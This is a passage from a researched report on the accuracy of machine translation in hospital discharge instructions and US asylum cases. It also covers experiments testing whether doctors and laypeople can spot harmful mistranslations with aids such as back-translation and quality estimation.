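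However, errors are unlikely to be independent. Software that mistranslates a drug's name will probably do so each time the name appears, and a doctor who types carelessly does so throughout a leaflet. Clustering puts the same number of errors in fewer leaflets. If 2% of sentences are harmful, a hundred leaflets of 20 sentences contain 40 harmful sentences on average. If these always came four to a leaflet, only ten leaflets would be affected, compared with 33 if errors were independent. At 8%, the number of affected leaflets would fall from 81 to 40.

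The total number of harmful sentences stays the same, so each affected patient gets several. A leaflet with four odd sentences may be easier to catch than a leaflet with one, but the error may also be more convincing if all four sentences name the same wrong drug.

### Software against professional translators

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine translations with professional ones. The 2019 and 2021 studies had no human translations to compare with Google's. The researchers took 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued to patients and obtained a professional and a machine translation of each in four languages. Professional translators who did not know which was which then scored the text in 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words.

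The hospital used Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural translation system. It had also considered a large language model, but its informatics staff worried that it might invent content. They tried to improve the translator by training it on the hospital's own translated documents, including 1,917 in Spanish and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff thought only the Vietnamese output improved. Microsoft did not offer this training for Somali, which turned out to need it most.

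The scorers counted an error as clinically impactful if it could harm a patient, impair care or delay it. One such error changed a warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery to "changes in poetry". Another changed "feeding tube" to "test tube" in an instruction for parents to check the tube's position before each feed.

| Language | Sections with an impactful error: software | Sections: professionals | Whole documents: software | Whole documents: professionals |
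|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Martos and colleagues scored sections, which contain several sentences, and counted errors that might only delay care. Their 52% for Chinese therefore doesn't show that software had become worse since 2019, when the figure seemed to be 8%. Their comparison of software with professionals is more useful, because the same person scored both versions of each text. The two scored about the same in Spanish, but in Somali almost every section that the software translated had an error that mattered.

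The Spanish results also contain a real example of clustering. Software and professionals each produced ten bad sections, but the software's were spread over eight documents and the professionals' over four. If errors were independent and all documents equally long, ten bad sections would fall in about nine of the 34 documents, so the software's errors were close to random and the professionals' were bunched. With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference. Even so, the same error rate per section can mean a different risk per patient.

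Most of the 34 instructions came from templates that the hospital reuses. If the software mistranslates a sentence in a template, every family that receives it may get the same error. Templates are also the easiest texts to protect, since a professional can translate each one once, as with the printed consent forms that police could have used.

### Large language models

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*. They took 20 discharge instructions, averaging 75 words, from a children's hospital and compared three translations of each in six languages: GPT-4o's, a professional's, and GPT-4o's edited by a professional. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers scored each translation from 1 to 5 without knowing its origin.

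GPT-4o's Armenian translations averaged 2.4 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professionals' translations. Its Somali translations were also poor, and its Arabic and Chinese translations were somewhat below the professional standard. Its Spanish and Bengali translations matched the professionals'. The Bengali result is surprising because researchers usually count Bengali among the languages with little digital text. These are average scores for whole texts, not error rates, and the scorers agreed only moderately for most languages.

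A conference abstract, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), is more favourable to software. Researchers had GPT-4o, Google Translate and professional interpreters translate 53 discharge instructions, including their typing mistakes, into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese. Other interpreters scored the translations blind. Both programs were "non-inferior" to the professionals in preserving information and meaning and in the severity of their errors, meaning that any shortfall was very probably smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The rate of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly, and the scorers often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

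The Chinese result contradicts the one from Seattle. The margin could be only part of the explanation. It was half a point on the 5-point scale in the abstract and a fifth of a point in Seattle, but Seattle's software trailed the professionals in Chinese by 0.91 points for severity and would have failed under either margin. The two studies also used different programs and different texts. The abstract compared the software with interpreters, who specialize in speech, and their written Chinese may be easier to match than that of the Seattle professionals, who were translators and specialize in writing.

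Smaller studies have reported very good results, but these are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions by a Large Language Model*, from January 2026, interpreters reviewed Spanish translations by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and flagged one for further review because of regional differences in vocabulary. The study had no human translations for comparison, and Spanish is the language that older software already translated well.

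Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found no harmful errors by ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each made harmful errors in Albanian and Portuguese, often by mishandling abbreviations. But the researchers used four short texts, so the ChatGPT-4 result is based on only 12 translations. A program that made a harmful error in one translation out of ten would have more than a one-in-four chance of making none in 12.

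*Evaluating LingualAI* (May 2026) compared software that translates speech between English and Spanish with certified human interpreters. The software preserved the meaning about as well, but the interpreters scored higher for overall quality (4.81 against 4.23 out of 5), mainly because they spoke more clearly and naturally. A frightened patient may well understand less from a flat voice with odd pauses, even if every word is right.

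### How far the rates have fallen

Chinese translation has improved most clearly. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation of patient-specific discharge instructions*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2019 study, tested both GPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency instructions. At least 90% of the Chinese sentences were accurate, compared with 81% in 2019, so the share of wrong sentences fell by about half or more. Spanish accuracy was also at least 90%, with no visible change from 92% in 2019. Spanish had little room to improve, and the professionals in Seattle made mistakes too.

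Potential harm seems to have fallen further. Kong and colleagues put it at 6% or less, which the review *Beyond translation* describes as a share of whole instruction sets, not of sentences. If that is right, the figure for Chinese is far below the roughly 41% of sets that the 2019 results imply. The comparison is rough because the 41% depends on the independence assumption and the texts may have differed in difficulty.

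In the same review, Russian translations were less accurate, with about 89% of sentences accurate for GPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, even though software has a great deal of Russian text to learn from. Together with the good Bengali scores, this suggests that the amount of training text is only a rough guide to quality, and that a hospital needs results for each language it wants to use.

No later study directly repeats the 2021 measurement of 55% for Armenian, but GPT-4o's score of 2.4 in 2025 suggests that machine translation for the language was still far from safe. None of these results shows a low error rate for Somali. The problem is worse where human translators are also scarce, as they are for Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea that software translates poorly. Nigatu (2025) studied medical translation into both languages and tested two methods, paraphrasing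 a sentence before translating it and translating it by way of a related language.

Most of the programs in these studies date from 2024, because testing, scoring and publication take a year or more. Current models are probably better, but a hospital that buys one today for its Somali patients has no published error rate for it, and the most recent published rates were alarming.

A readable translation can still be inaccurate. *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, from August 2026, describes an earlier evaluation of 400 GPT-4o translations at two medical centres. Raters generally found the translations readable, but some contained potentially harmful errors, and factual correctness varied considerably between languages.

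### What patients get without the software

Elaine Khoong, who led the 2019 study, thought Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". Most patients who need a translation don't get one. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Martos and colleagues write that hospitals can sometimes get a professional translation in 90 to 120 minutes, but usually wait several days. By then the patient has gone home with an English leaflet. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* quotes a group of researchers who say patients "face unsafe care" because translations rarely arrive in time.

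Professional translators also make errors. In Seattle, 59% of their Chinese documents contained at least one error that the scorers considered clinically impactful. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, a small study from 2016, found that the professional Spanish translator did not do significantly better than Google and wrote one sentence that could have harmed a patient. Software should therefore have to match a realistic professional rather than a perfect one, and it appears to have done so for Spanish leaflets.

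Many patients rely on a relative instead. In-person trained interpreters are more accurate than untrained people such as family members, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, from June 2026. None of the comparisons above tested software against relatives, so we can't tell from them whether an app is safer than a relative. A relative can ask the doctor what "hold" means, but may also soften bad news or not know the word for "kidney".

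The argument that a machine translation is better than none is strong for Spanish. If 92% of sentences are right and 2% could do harm, a patient who can't read English gains far more than they risk. The argument is weak for a language in which nearly every section has an impactful error. Patients who read a mistranslated instruction to keep taking a medicine have no reason to question it, whereas with no leaflet they could read, they would know they lacked information and might telephone or ask a neighbour.

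Most American hospitals can reach an interpreter by telephone, as Taira and colleagues point out, so comparing machine translation with "nothing" is also not quite right. They recommend that staff hand over the instructions in English, have the interpreter translate them aloud, and then ask the patient to explain them back. This last step, called teach-back, would have exposed the soybean error without the doctor needing to know any Chinese. But the patient must still remember the conversation at home. A machine translation could help with that, particularly if it comes with the English original, so that a bilingual friend or the next doctor can compare the two.

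Editing machine translations is another way to save time. The professional translators in Brewster and colleagues' study took 7.1 minutes on average to correct a text by GPT-4o, against 16.8 minutes to translate one from scratch. Scorers rated the corrected texts about as highly as the purely human ones, and often higher. The Armenian drafts were very poor, and correcting them took almost as long as translating from scratch, but the corrected texts still scored higher than the human translations (3.9 against 3.6).

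GPT-4o's Somali translations were among its worst, yet editors spent only 3.9 minutes on each Somali text, compared with 21 minutes to translate one from scratch. The edited texts were less complete and less fluent than the professional translations. The editors may have worked fast, but they may also have let errors through because they already had a draft. Editing saves hospitals little time if much of the delay comes from waiting for an editor to become free.

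### Dosage errors and unrecorded injuries

Machine translation usually gets numbers right, but it may get the units and instructions around them wrong. In the text that Carol Bereuter saw, "micro" became "milli". A daily dose of 75 micrograms is ordinary for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. A dose of 75 milligrams would take hundreds of tablets, so a pharmacist would stop it and most patients would not take more than one box. The same mistake is more dangerous with a liquid or an injection, because a wrong amount is easier to prepare.

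Less striking errors are more likely to go unnoticed. Translating "stop taking" as "keep taking" changes no numbers, and the patient already has the tablets at home. In the Valium example, the dose and interval were correct, but the translation no longer named the drug. A program that only compared the numbers in the two texts would have missed both errors.

None of these tests was designed to find injured patients, and none identified one. Realtid's account of Bereuter's discovery named no patient either. The clinicians and translators who scored the sentences estimated what could happen if someone followed them. Some patients would ask a pharmacist, notice that the sentence made no sense, or recover anyway. In the police cases, by contrast, the people affected and the consequences are known, but there is no measured error rate.

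Injuries would probably go unrecorded. The patient is at home when the mistake takes effect. If they return to hospital because they took the wrong dose, staff may conclude that they ignored their instructions, and the patient can't contradict them without knowing the original English instructions. Patients with limited English already have more medication errors and more unplanned return visits, so a few extra cases caused by software would not stand out. As in the roadside cases, there may also be no copy of the translation.

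A hospital could trace harm from translation errors more easily than a police force could, because it already stores the English instructions and knows which patients come back. If it saved each translation with its source and the name and version of the program, a bilingual reviewer could read the leaflets given to returning patients and check whether any of them had followed a mistranslated instruction.

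## Asylum and immigration cases, 2020 to 2026

People who ask for asylum in the United States usually have to tell their story several times. They may tell it to a border officer, to an asylum officer, in a written application and to a judge. Immigration courts accept applications only in English. Each version may pass through a different interpreter or translation program, and officials compare the versions.

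A one-in-ten chance of persecution is generally enough for asylum. Becker explains in *Deportation by Language* (2026), a law review article, that many applicants have no evidence except their own word. A case can therefore depend on whether the official believes the applicant, and a discrepancy between two versions of the applicant's account can be a reason for disbelief.

Mistranslation can make honest asylum applicants appear to contradict themselves, as liars do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a written statement contains 30 details that an official can compare with the interview, and that translation software alters one detail in a hundred. If the errors are independent, about 26% of honest applicants would have at least one discrepancy. An official who doesn't know that software translated the statement would have no reason to suspect that it caused the discrepancy.

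### From "I" to "we"

In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, who translates Afghan languages for Respond Crisis Translation, worked with a Pashto-speaking woman whose asylum claim a US court had refused. According to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), the woman had said in her first interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to say that others were with her. The judge rejected her claim because of this discrepancy. Mirkhail reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

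Rest of World doesn't say who used the tool. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Justice Department, runs the immigration courts. EOIR's *Language Access in Immigration Court* (2023), a memo to judges, quotes the rule that whoever submits a foreign-language document must also supply an English translation. The woman or someone helping her therefore probably used the software, unless detention staff did it for her. The translator must also sign a certificate stating that they are competent and that the translation is accurate. If anyone signed one, they vouched for a text they had not checked properly. But someone may have used the program to fill in the English form directly, with no separate document to certify.

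Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* instead attributes the case to the government's reliance on machine translation. It adds that the software changed every "I" in the statement, and that the woman eventually won after Respond's translators stepped in. If every "I" had changed, her personal account would have been written entirely as "we", which is odd enough that the judge could have asked about it. An interpreter at the hearing could have translated the original sentence aloud in under a minute.

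Other retellings differ on basic facts. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator described a "recent" translation from Dari, not Pashto. The pronouns, the kind of mismatch and the judge's refusal were the same. This is probably the same case, though there may have been two similar ones.

The AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* says that "a US agency" refused the claim, and names the immigration agency USCIS as the alleged user of the software. Its only source, Rest of World, reported that a court had refused the claim and mentioned USCIS only for its use of Google Translate on social media posts. An immigration court is part of an agency, but USCIS doesn't run it. The database's version is probably a misreading, and the account that a judge refused the claim is better supported.

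### "My boss" and "beautiful horizon"

In the second case, a woman fleeing domestic violence described abuse by "mi jefe". The phrase usually means "my boss", but she was using it colloquially for her father. *The Automation of Deportation?* (Browning, 2025), a law review article by a retired Texas appeals judge, reports that software translated it as "my boss" and that officials refused her application. Respond calls the refusal "initial" and says she later won with its help. Neither Browning nor Respond says who used the software, whether the words came from an interview or a written statement, or how the mistake was found.

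The error could have changed the legal basis of her claim. Asylum protects people from persecution based on their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A lawyer may be able to argue that a family is such a group, but would find it harder to argue that a workplace is. The Spanish phrase usually does mean "my boss", so a human translator who didn't know the slang could have made the same mistake. But a human translator could also have noticed that a boss was unexpected in an account of domestic violence, and asked her about it.

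More evidence survives from the third case. A Brazilian man known by the pseudonym Carlos fled after a gang murdered his son in front of him, and spent six months in an immigration detention centre in Calexico, California. He spoke Portuguese and could not read or write. According to Browning, who draws on a Guardian report, staff who spoke only English and Spanish tried to help him with a translation tool, but it could not handle his regional dialect.

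The resulting application gave his home city and state incorrectly and translated the city name Belo Horizonte as "beautiful horizon". The answer about what he had suffered began "YES THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON", leaving the Portuguese word for "gang" untranslated, and later described him being slapped "IN THE POLICE".

Respond lists his case as one it won. Neither Respond nor Browning says how the errors were found, or whether an official had refused him because of them.

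Much of the fault was human. The staff apparently meant well, but they submitted, or let him submit, an English text that any English speaker could see was broken. Portuguese is widely spoken, and a telephone interpreter could have corrected the form. The error in the Afghan statement was harder to catch because the sentence with "we" was normal English.

### One organization's evidence

All three cases come from Respond Crisis Translation, which supplies human translators and asks for donations on the same pages where it describes the cases. That gives it an interest in reporting machine errors, though it doesn't make the accounts false. Its translators are among the few people who see both the original documents and their English translations, and Mirkhail identified a specific error after reading the documents. But the accounts are hard to verify because they don't name the cases, give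 docket numbers or identify the software, and asylum files are confidential.

Carlos's case is the best supported, because some of the wording on his form has been published. The Afghan case is next, with a named translator and a clear account of how the error affected the decision, although the details vary. The "mi jefe" case has little more than a phrase and an outcome. A redacted refusal, printed beside the original statement and its translation, would be much better evidence in any of the three.

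Repetition has made the evidence look stronger than it is. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites the Afghan case as an example of a systemic problem but adds no evidence. Browning relies on press reports for all three cases, so his article doesn't independently confirm them.

The estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of one translator's Afghan cases may have begun as a prediction. In Rest of World's report, published months earlier, Muhammed Yaseen of Respond Crisis Translation said that "if we rely on machines", he expected at least 40% of asylum decisions to be incorrect. Respond's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* also quotes him as saying what would happen if machines were relied on. If he is also the translator whose estimate Respond's founder later gave to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, his prediction was repeated as a finding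 about cases he had handled. The two versions also measure different things, since many translation problems don't lead to a wrong decision.

According to Yaseen, the tools he tested could not translate some Dari dialect words for relatives, or some military ranks. A former soldier who fought alongside US forces may need to prove his rank to show why the Taliban would look for him. If his rank differs between two documents, he may look like an impostor.

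### Spanish speakers on paper

Translation can also fail because someone has already recorded the wrong language for a person. Becker studied people from Latin America who speak Indigenous languages and little or no Spanish. Officials may record them as Spanish speakers because of the country they come from or because they know a few Spanish words, and that record is then passed from one office to the next.

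In 2007 an immigration judge ordered the deportation of Victor Garcia Garcia, a Maya man from Guatemala who spoke K'iche'. The only interpreter at his hearing spoke Spanish. Garcia Garcia didn't ask for asylum, contest the order or appeal. After more violence in Guatemala he fled again in 2015, and this time an asylum officer interviewed him through a K'iche' interpreter. He explained that when people spoke to him in Spanish, "I just remain quiet because I don't understand." He eventually won protection from being sent back, but his earlier deportation had made him ineligible for asylum. According to Becker, a federal appeals court later wrote that he would apparently have won asylum if he had applied the first time.

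The failure at the 2007 hearing was entirely human, since no software was used. A perfect Spanish translation program would not have helped, and might have made the record more convincing, because it would correctly translate a K'iche' speaker's "sí" as "yes" even if he hadn't understood the question.

People who speak Indigenous languages often lose their cases more frequently than others. Becker took these figures from immigration court data.

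| Recorded language | Lost, 2000 to mid-2025 | Lost, fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Q'eqchi' | 87% | 73% |
| K'anjob'al | 86% | 79% |
| K'iche' | 83% | 75% |
| Spanish | 74% | 59% |
| All asylum seekers | 58% | 48% |

The figures don't show that language caused the difference. The court's location matters a great deal. Speakers of Mam, another Mayan language, have lost only 50% of their cases since 2000, which Becker attributes to the many Mam speakers whose cases go to San Francisco, where judges refused only 19% of claims in 2023. Lawyers, poverty and the kind of persecution people fled could matter too. But the Spanish row includes Indigenous-language speakers whom officials recorded as Spanish speakers by mistake. If they lose more often than others in that row, the real gap is larger than it looks.

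Nobody knows how many people this affects. The estimates Becker collected for recent arrivals at the Mexican border range from 10% to 44%, but the highest comes from interviews with 39 people in two shelters. Her ten interviews were with legal advocates and language professionals, so she relies on documents alone for officials' explanations.

To avoid the mistake, the 2023 memo told judges to ask "What is the language you speak and understand the best?" instead of "Do you speak Spanish?" It also warned that an interpreter and an applicant may speak different variants of the same language. Mexico alone has 68 recognized Indigenous languages with 364 variants. Translation software has a similar problem when its menu groups different variants under one language. In 2023 Leila Lorenzo, Respond's policy director, told PBS that Google Translate included Dari under Persian, although Afghans and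 Iranians speak differently.

### What the agencies disclose

The memo also told judges not to advise people to use Google Translate for court filings, because such services "are not sufficiently accurate" for official documents or sworn statements. EOIR cancelled the memo in February 2025. In *Cancellation of Director's Memorandum 23-02* (Owen, 2025), its acting director objected that the memo patronized judges, pressed them to extend deadlines and made them inspect detention centre libraries. She wrote that EOIR remained committed to professional interpreters "in all appropriate cases".

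Her memo doesn't repeat the warning about Google Translate or mention the software at all. A memo cannot cancel the rule requiring a translator's certificate, because that rule is a federal regulation. But judges now have less written guidance on machine translation. Becker notes that in March 2025 the government also rescinded the executive order requiring federal agencies to publish plans for serving people who don't speak English.

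The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI systems. Around the end of 2024 it listed a real-time translation tool that one of its agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), was developing. DHS judged that the tool did not affect people's rights, partly because staff would not use it "alone" for vital materials. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, published in January 2025, argued that agents would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines. Someone who misses a deadline because of a mistranslation can lose a right even if no document involved looked "vital" at the time.

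DHS later changed its assessment. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 inventory rates ICE's "Real-Time Language Translation Services" as high-impact. ICE uses the tool, developed with Microsoft Azure, in immigration interviews. Systems are high-impact when their output can be a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them for harm, train staff and provide a way to appeal.

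The inventory published in January 2026 listed the tool as not yet deployed, but the July inventory gives its start date as June 2025. A lawyer whose client had an ICE interview in autumn 2025 would have had no reason to suspect that software had translated it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the new entry for naming the supplier, the risks and the steps taken against them, but criticized the year's delay. FedScoop mentions no error rate for any language, though a lawyer would need one to judge whether a particular interview was reliable. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

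Translation is a small part of the fast-growing list of AI uses at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The DHS inventory grew from 67 AI uses in 2023 to 158 active ones at the end of 2024, according to Just Security. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that law enforcement was the most common use in 2025. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that DHS relied heavily on a process for exempting systems that would otherwise count as high-impact. ICE uses software to translate emails and the contents of phones. DHS did not class that software as affecting rights, because a person reviews the output.

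Other descriptions of official use are less reliable. Browning writes that CBP Translate, an app for border officers, handles only English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. PBS and Just Security report a three-language limit for CBP One, a different app that people used to seek border appointments until January 2025, so Browning may have confused the two. He also calls the contractors Lionbridge and TransPerfect machine translation firms. Rest of World describes them more carefully as translation companies that also offer machine translation, and explains that each agency decides whether to use it, so a contract with either company doesn't show that an agency used machine translation.

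USCIS also uses a tool called Asylum Text Analytics, which compares the written stories in asylum applications to find shared wording that might indicate plagiarism. If many applicants use the same translation program, different originals could come out in similar stock phrases, which the tool might flag. No reported case shows this happening, but the agency could test it by translating a set of genuine, unrelated statements and counting how many the tool flags.

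Browning's European examples concern software that does things other than translate, so they don't show how often European asylum offices use translation software or how well it works. France is exploring AI to detect forged documents and analyse residence permit applications, and Portugal uses it to authenticate documents for citizenship. A German program that assesses whether asylum seekers' information is plausible probably gave about 900 false results in 6,000 uses, or 15%. In April 2023 the German embassy to Afghanistan deleted a post in Pashto after native speakers ridiculed it, and some said that not one sentence was legible. It isn't known whether a person or a program wrote the post, but nobody competent in Pashto can have checked it.

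### Shortages, backlogs and cost

The agencies justify using translation software by saying they have too few interpreters and too many applicants. In December 2022, 1.6 million asylum applications were waiting for a decision, and by the end of 2024 the immigration courts' total backlog had reached 3.6 million cases. USCIS reported difficulty finding competent translators for any Indigenous language of Central America. In fiscal year 2019, ICE received 47 requests for interpreters of Garifuna, a language of the Caribbean coast, and met none.

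Delay also harms applicants. A detained applicant may wait months for an interpreter, unable to describe an illness to a doctor, and may give up a good claim to get out of detention. A rough translation of a doctor's question about pain is better than none. Cost also matters. GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*, a market analysis for government contractors, puts new funding for ICE's mobile translation app in 2026 at $1.4 million, a small sum for an agency that would otherwise pay interpreters by the hour.

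Sonya Rao, a scholar whom Becker cites, argues that companies often create interpreter shortages by refusing to pay market rates, and that many Indigenous interpreters are easy to find. Smaller organizations with less money do find them. The government added to its backlog when it dismissed thirty immigration judges and senior staff in early 2025.

The bigger difficulty is that translation software is often weakest in the languages with the fewest interpreters, as with medical texts in Amharic and Tigrinya. It could translate Spanish or Portuguese fairly well, but an agency can most easily reach an interpreter by telephone for those languages. Garifuna interpreters are scarce, but that doesn't make a machine translation reliable.

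Before refusing someone over a discrepancy, an officer or judge could have an interpreter check the disputed sentence against the original. This would not require retranslating every document in the backlog, and it would have taken minutes in the Afghan case. It would not help someone whose statement left out an important fact, because there may be no discrepancy to check. It also would not help someone like Garcia Garcia, who never made a statement because nobody had asked him in a language he understood.

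## Whether people notice a wrong translation: experiments, 2018 to 2026

Which translation errors a person can notice depends first on which of the two languages they know. The judge who refused a Pashto speaker's asylum claim because "I" had become "we" could have read the English statement repeatedly without finding the error. Uma Mirkhail found it because she could also read the original.

| Checker | Example | Can notice | Cannot notice without help |
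|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the target | Police officer reading a translated post | Clumsy wording, contradictions, odd content | A fluent, plausible sentence with the wrong meaning |
| Reads only the source | Doctor handing over translated instructions | Typing errors and ambiguous words in the original | Any error in the translation |
| Reads both | Translator checking a machine's draft | In principle, any difference in meaning | Errors that only the speaker, a recording or a specialist could settle |

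Researchers have tested all three, though mostly in low-stakes settings and with languages that software translates fairly well.

### People who read only the translation

Martindale and Carpuat cited the 2017 arrest over a Facebook greeting as an example of what misplaced trust in machine translation can do. In their 2018 pilot, American adults from a survey panel read five machine translations of short news passages. Everyone saw the same three good translations first. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw one that read well but had the wrong meaning. The fifth was good again. After reading each translation, participants rated their trust in it and in the system, then rated both again after seeing a human translation of the same passage.

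The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the opposite, because people who accept a machine's answer and then learn that it was wrong usually lose more trust than people who had doubted it. But after reading the human translation, the misled group rated the misleading one at 3.11, compared with 3.00 before. That rise is small enough to be chance, but trust did not collapse. In the group that saw the clumsy translation, trust recovered as soon as people read the next good one.

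The pilot used only one passage for each kind of error, and the clumsy translation was also fairly inaccurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. Participants had nothing at stake. Martindale and Carpuat also didn't check that people had understood the human translation, so some may not have realized they had been misled, even with the correct version on the screen.

Both researchers later joined a larger test, reported in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The team asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Visitors saw her Spanish messages with English translations, judged each translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly. Two of the four translations were wrong. In one message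 she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor. The translation, "Write letters and signs of many languages", suggested a wall of sticky notes.

The 36 visitors with very good Spanish noticed every type of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings, and misleading translations often led them to the wrong picture. The 63 with no Spanish did not notice the clumsy English either, although other English speakers had recognized it as clumsy when the researchers were preparing the test. A police officer or nurse who knows a little Spanish may therefore be hardly better at catching a dangerous error than one who knows none.

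The type of error made no significant difference to how confident visitors were in their choice of picture. This is a problem for any policy that relies on users to ask for help when they feel unsure, as the US immigration agency's manual on refugees' social media posts did. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations because they had no other way to decide, not because they were convinced the translations were right.

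Visitors also rated how willing they would be to use the system again. The average was 2.81 out of 5 after clumsy translations, 2.90 after misleading ones that affected the choice of picture, and 3.00 after inaccurate ones that did not. The differences are small, but misleading translations lowered trust, unlike in the 2018 pilot. This is most likely because visitors found out at once that they had picked the wrong picture, whereas an immigration officer who misreads a translated joke is not corrected.

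### People who can read only the original

A doctor who can't read Chinese could use two kinds of software to help her judge the translation in a Chinese leaflet she gives a patient. One translates the Chinese back into English (back-translation), and the other predicts how good the translation is (quality estimation).

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues tested both aids on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. About three in ten already used Google Translate at least monthly when writing discharge instructions. The researchers took 28 sentences from six real sets of emergency-department instructions, favouring complex wording and words with several meanings, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations accurate and 13 inaccurate, and rated nine of the 28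 as at least a moderate clinical risk.

Participants first decided, without help, whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and how confident they were. Then they decided again with an aid. Thirty physicians saw a quality estimation label, which could say that the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of its meaning, or missed significant parts. The other 35 saw a back-translation. The researchers combined accuracy and confidence in a single score:

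score = (1/S) × Σ (± c/5)

S is the number of sentences and c is the physician's confidence in each decision, from 1 to 5. A right decision counts as positive and a wrong one as negative, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. The published scores appear to be percentages, so 100 would be perfect and guessing would give about 0.

Quality estimation raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation made no significant difference (7.9 without it, 8.6 with it). Even the better result is modest, since a physician who always chose the middle confidence level would match it by being right about 66% of the time.

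For translations that could have harmed a patient, back-translation worked much better.

| English sentence (shortened) | Clinical risk of the Chinese | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fainting was due to a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Take Norco for pain, but do not drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
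| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Resume two epilepsy drugs, with a week's "clonazepam bridge" | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

A "bridge" here is a short course of a drug that covers a gap in treatment. In the last translation, the diagnosis became "seizure of seizure" and "bridge" became part of the drug's name. Almost any doctor who saw that in English would stop to question it.

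Quality estimation did worse on these sentences because the software overrated them. It labelled two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the source and gave only two its lowest label. Physicians who relied on it could check neither this software nor the translation program.

Back-translation made physicians worse at accepting good translations. Translating the Chinese back into English adds errors, so an accurate translation can come back as strange English. The score treats withholding a good translation and handing over a dangerous one as equally bad. In a hospital, handing over a dangerous translation is usually worse, especially if an interpreter has already explained the instructions aloud, as the researchers told participants to assume. On this evidence, back-translation is the better choice for a doctor who wants to avoid the worst errors, despite its lower score.

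Back-translation can also give people false confidence, because translating the text back sometimes repairs an error. In a 2021 experiment by Vilém Zouhar and others, described by Mehandru and colleagues, people wrote to a hotel in a language they didn't speak. Back-translation made them much more confident, but the translations were no better.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing official COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant judged 20 translations, half of them safe to share, first alone and then with one of the aids:

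- coloured highlights on suspected errors
- a short explanation of the translation's quality, written by a large language model
- a back-translation
- a table of questions and answers

Software made the table by writing questions about the English text and answering each one twice, once from the English and once from the back-translation. If the two answers to a question such as "How long should a sick person stay at home?" differed, the user could spot a changed number without comparing whole paragraphs.

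Every aid except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The table helped most, and participants also rated it the most helpful and least tiring. The explanations and highlights, which gave the software's verdict directly, made people change their minds more often, but too often from right to wrong. The physicians in the 2023 experiment had said they most wanted a simple verdict and an indication of where the errors were, so asking users what they want may not be the best way to choose an aid.

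Even so, only 25 of the 73 participants got more than 70% of their decisions right overall, when guessing would give 50%. Participants were also better at recognizing good translations than bad ones. The researchers had introduced the errors deliberately, and real errors may be easier or harder to spot. Like back-translation, the table can't reveal an error that is repaired when the text is translated back, because the answers stay the same.

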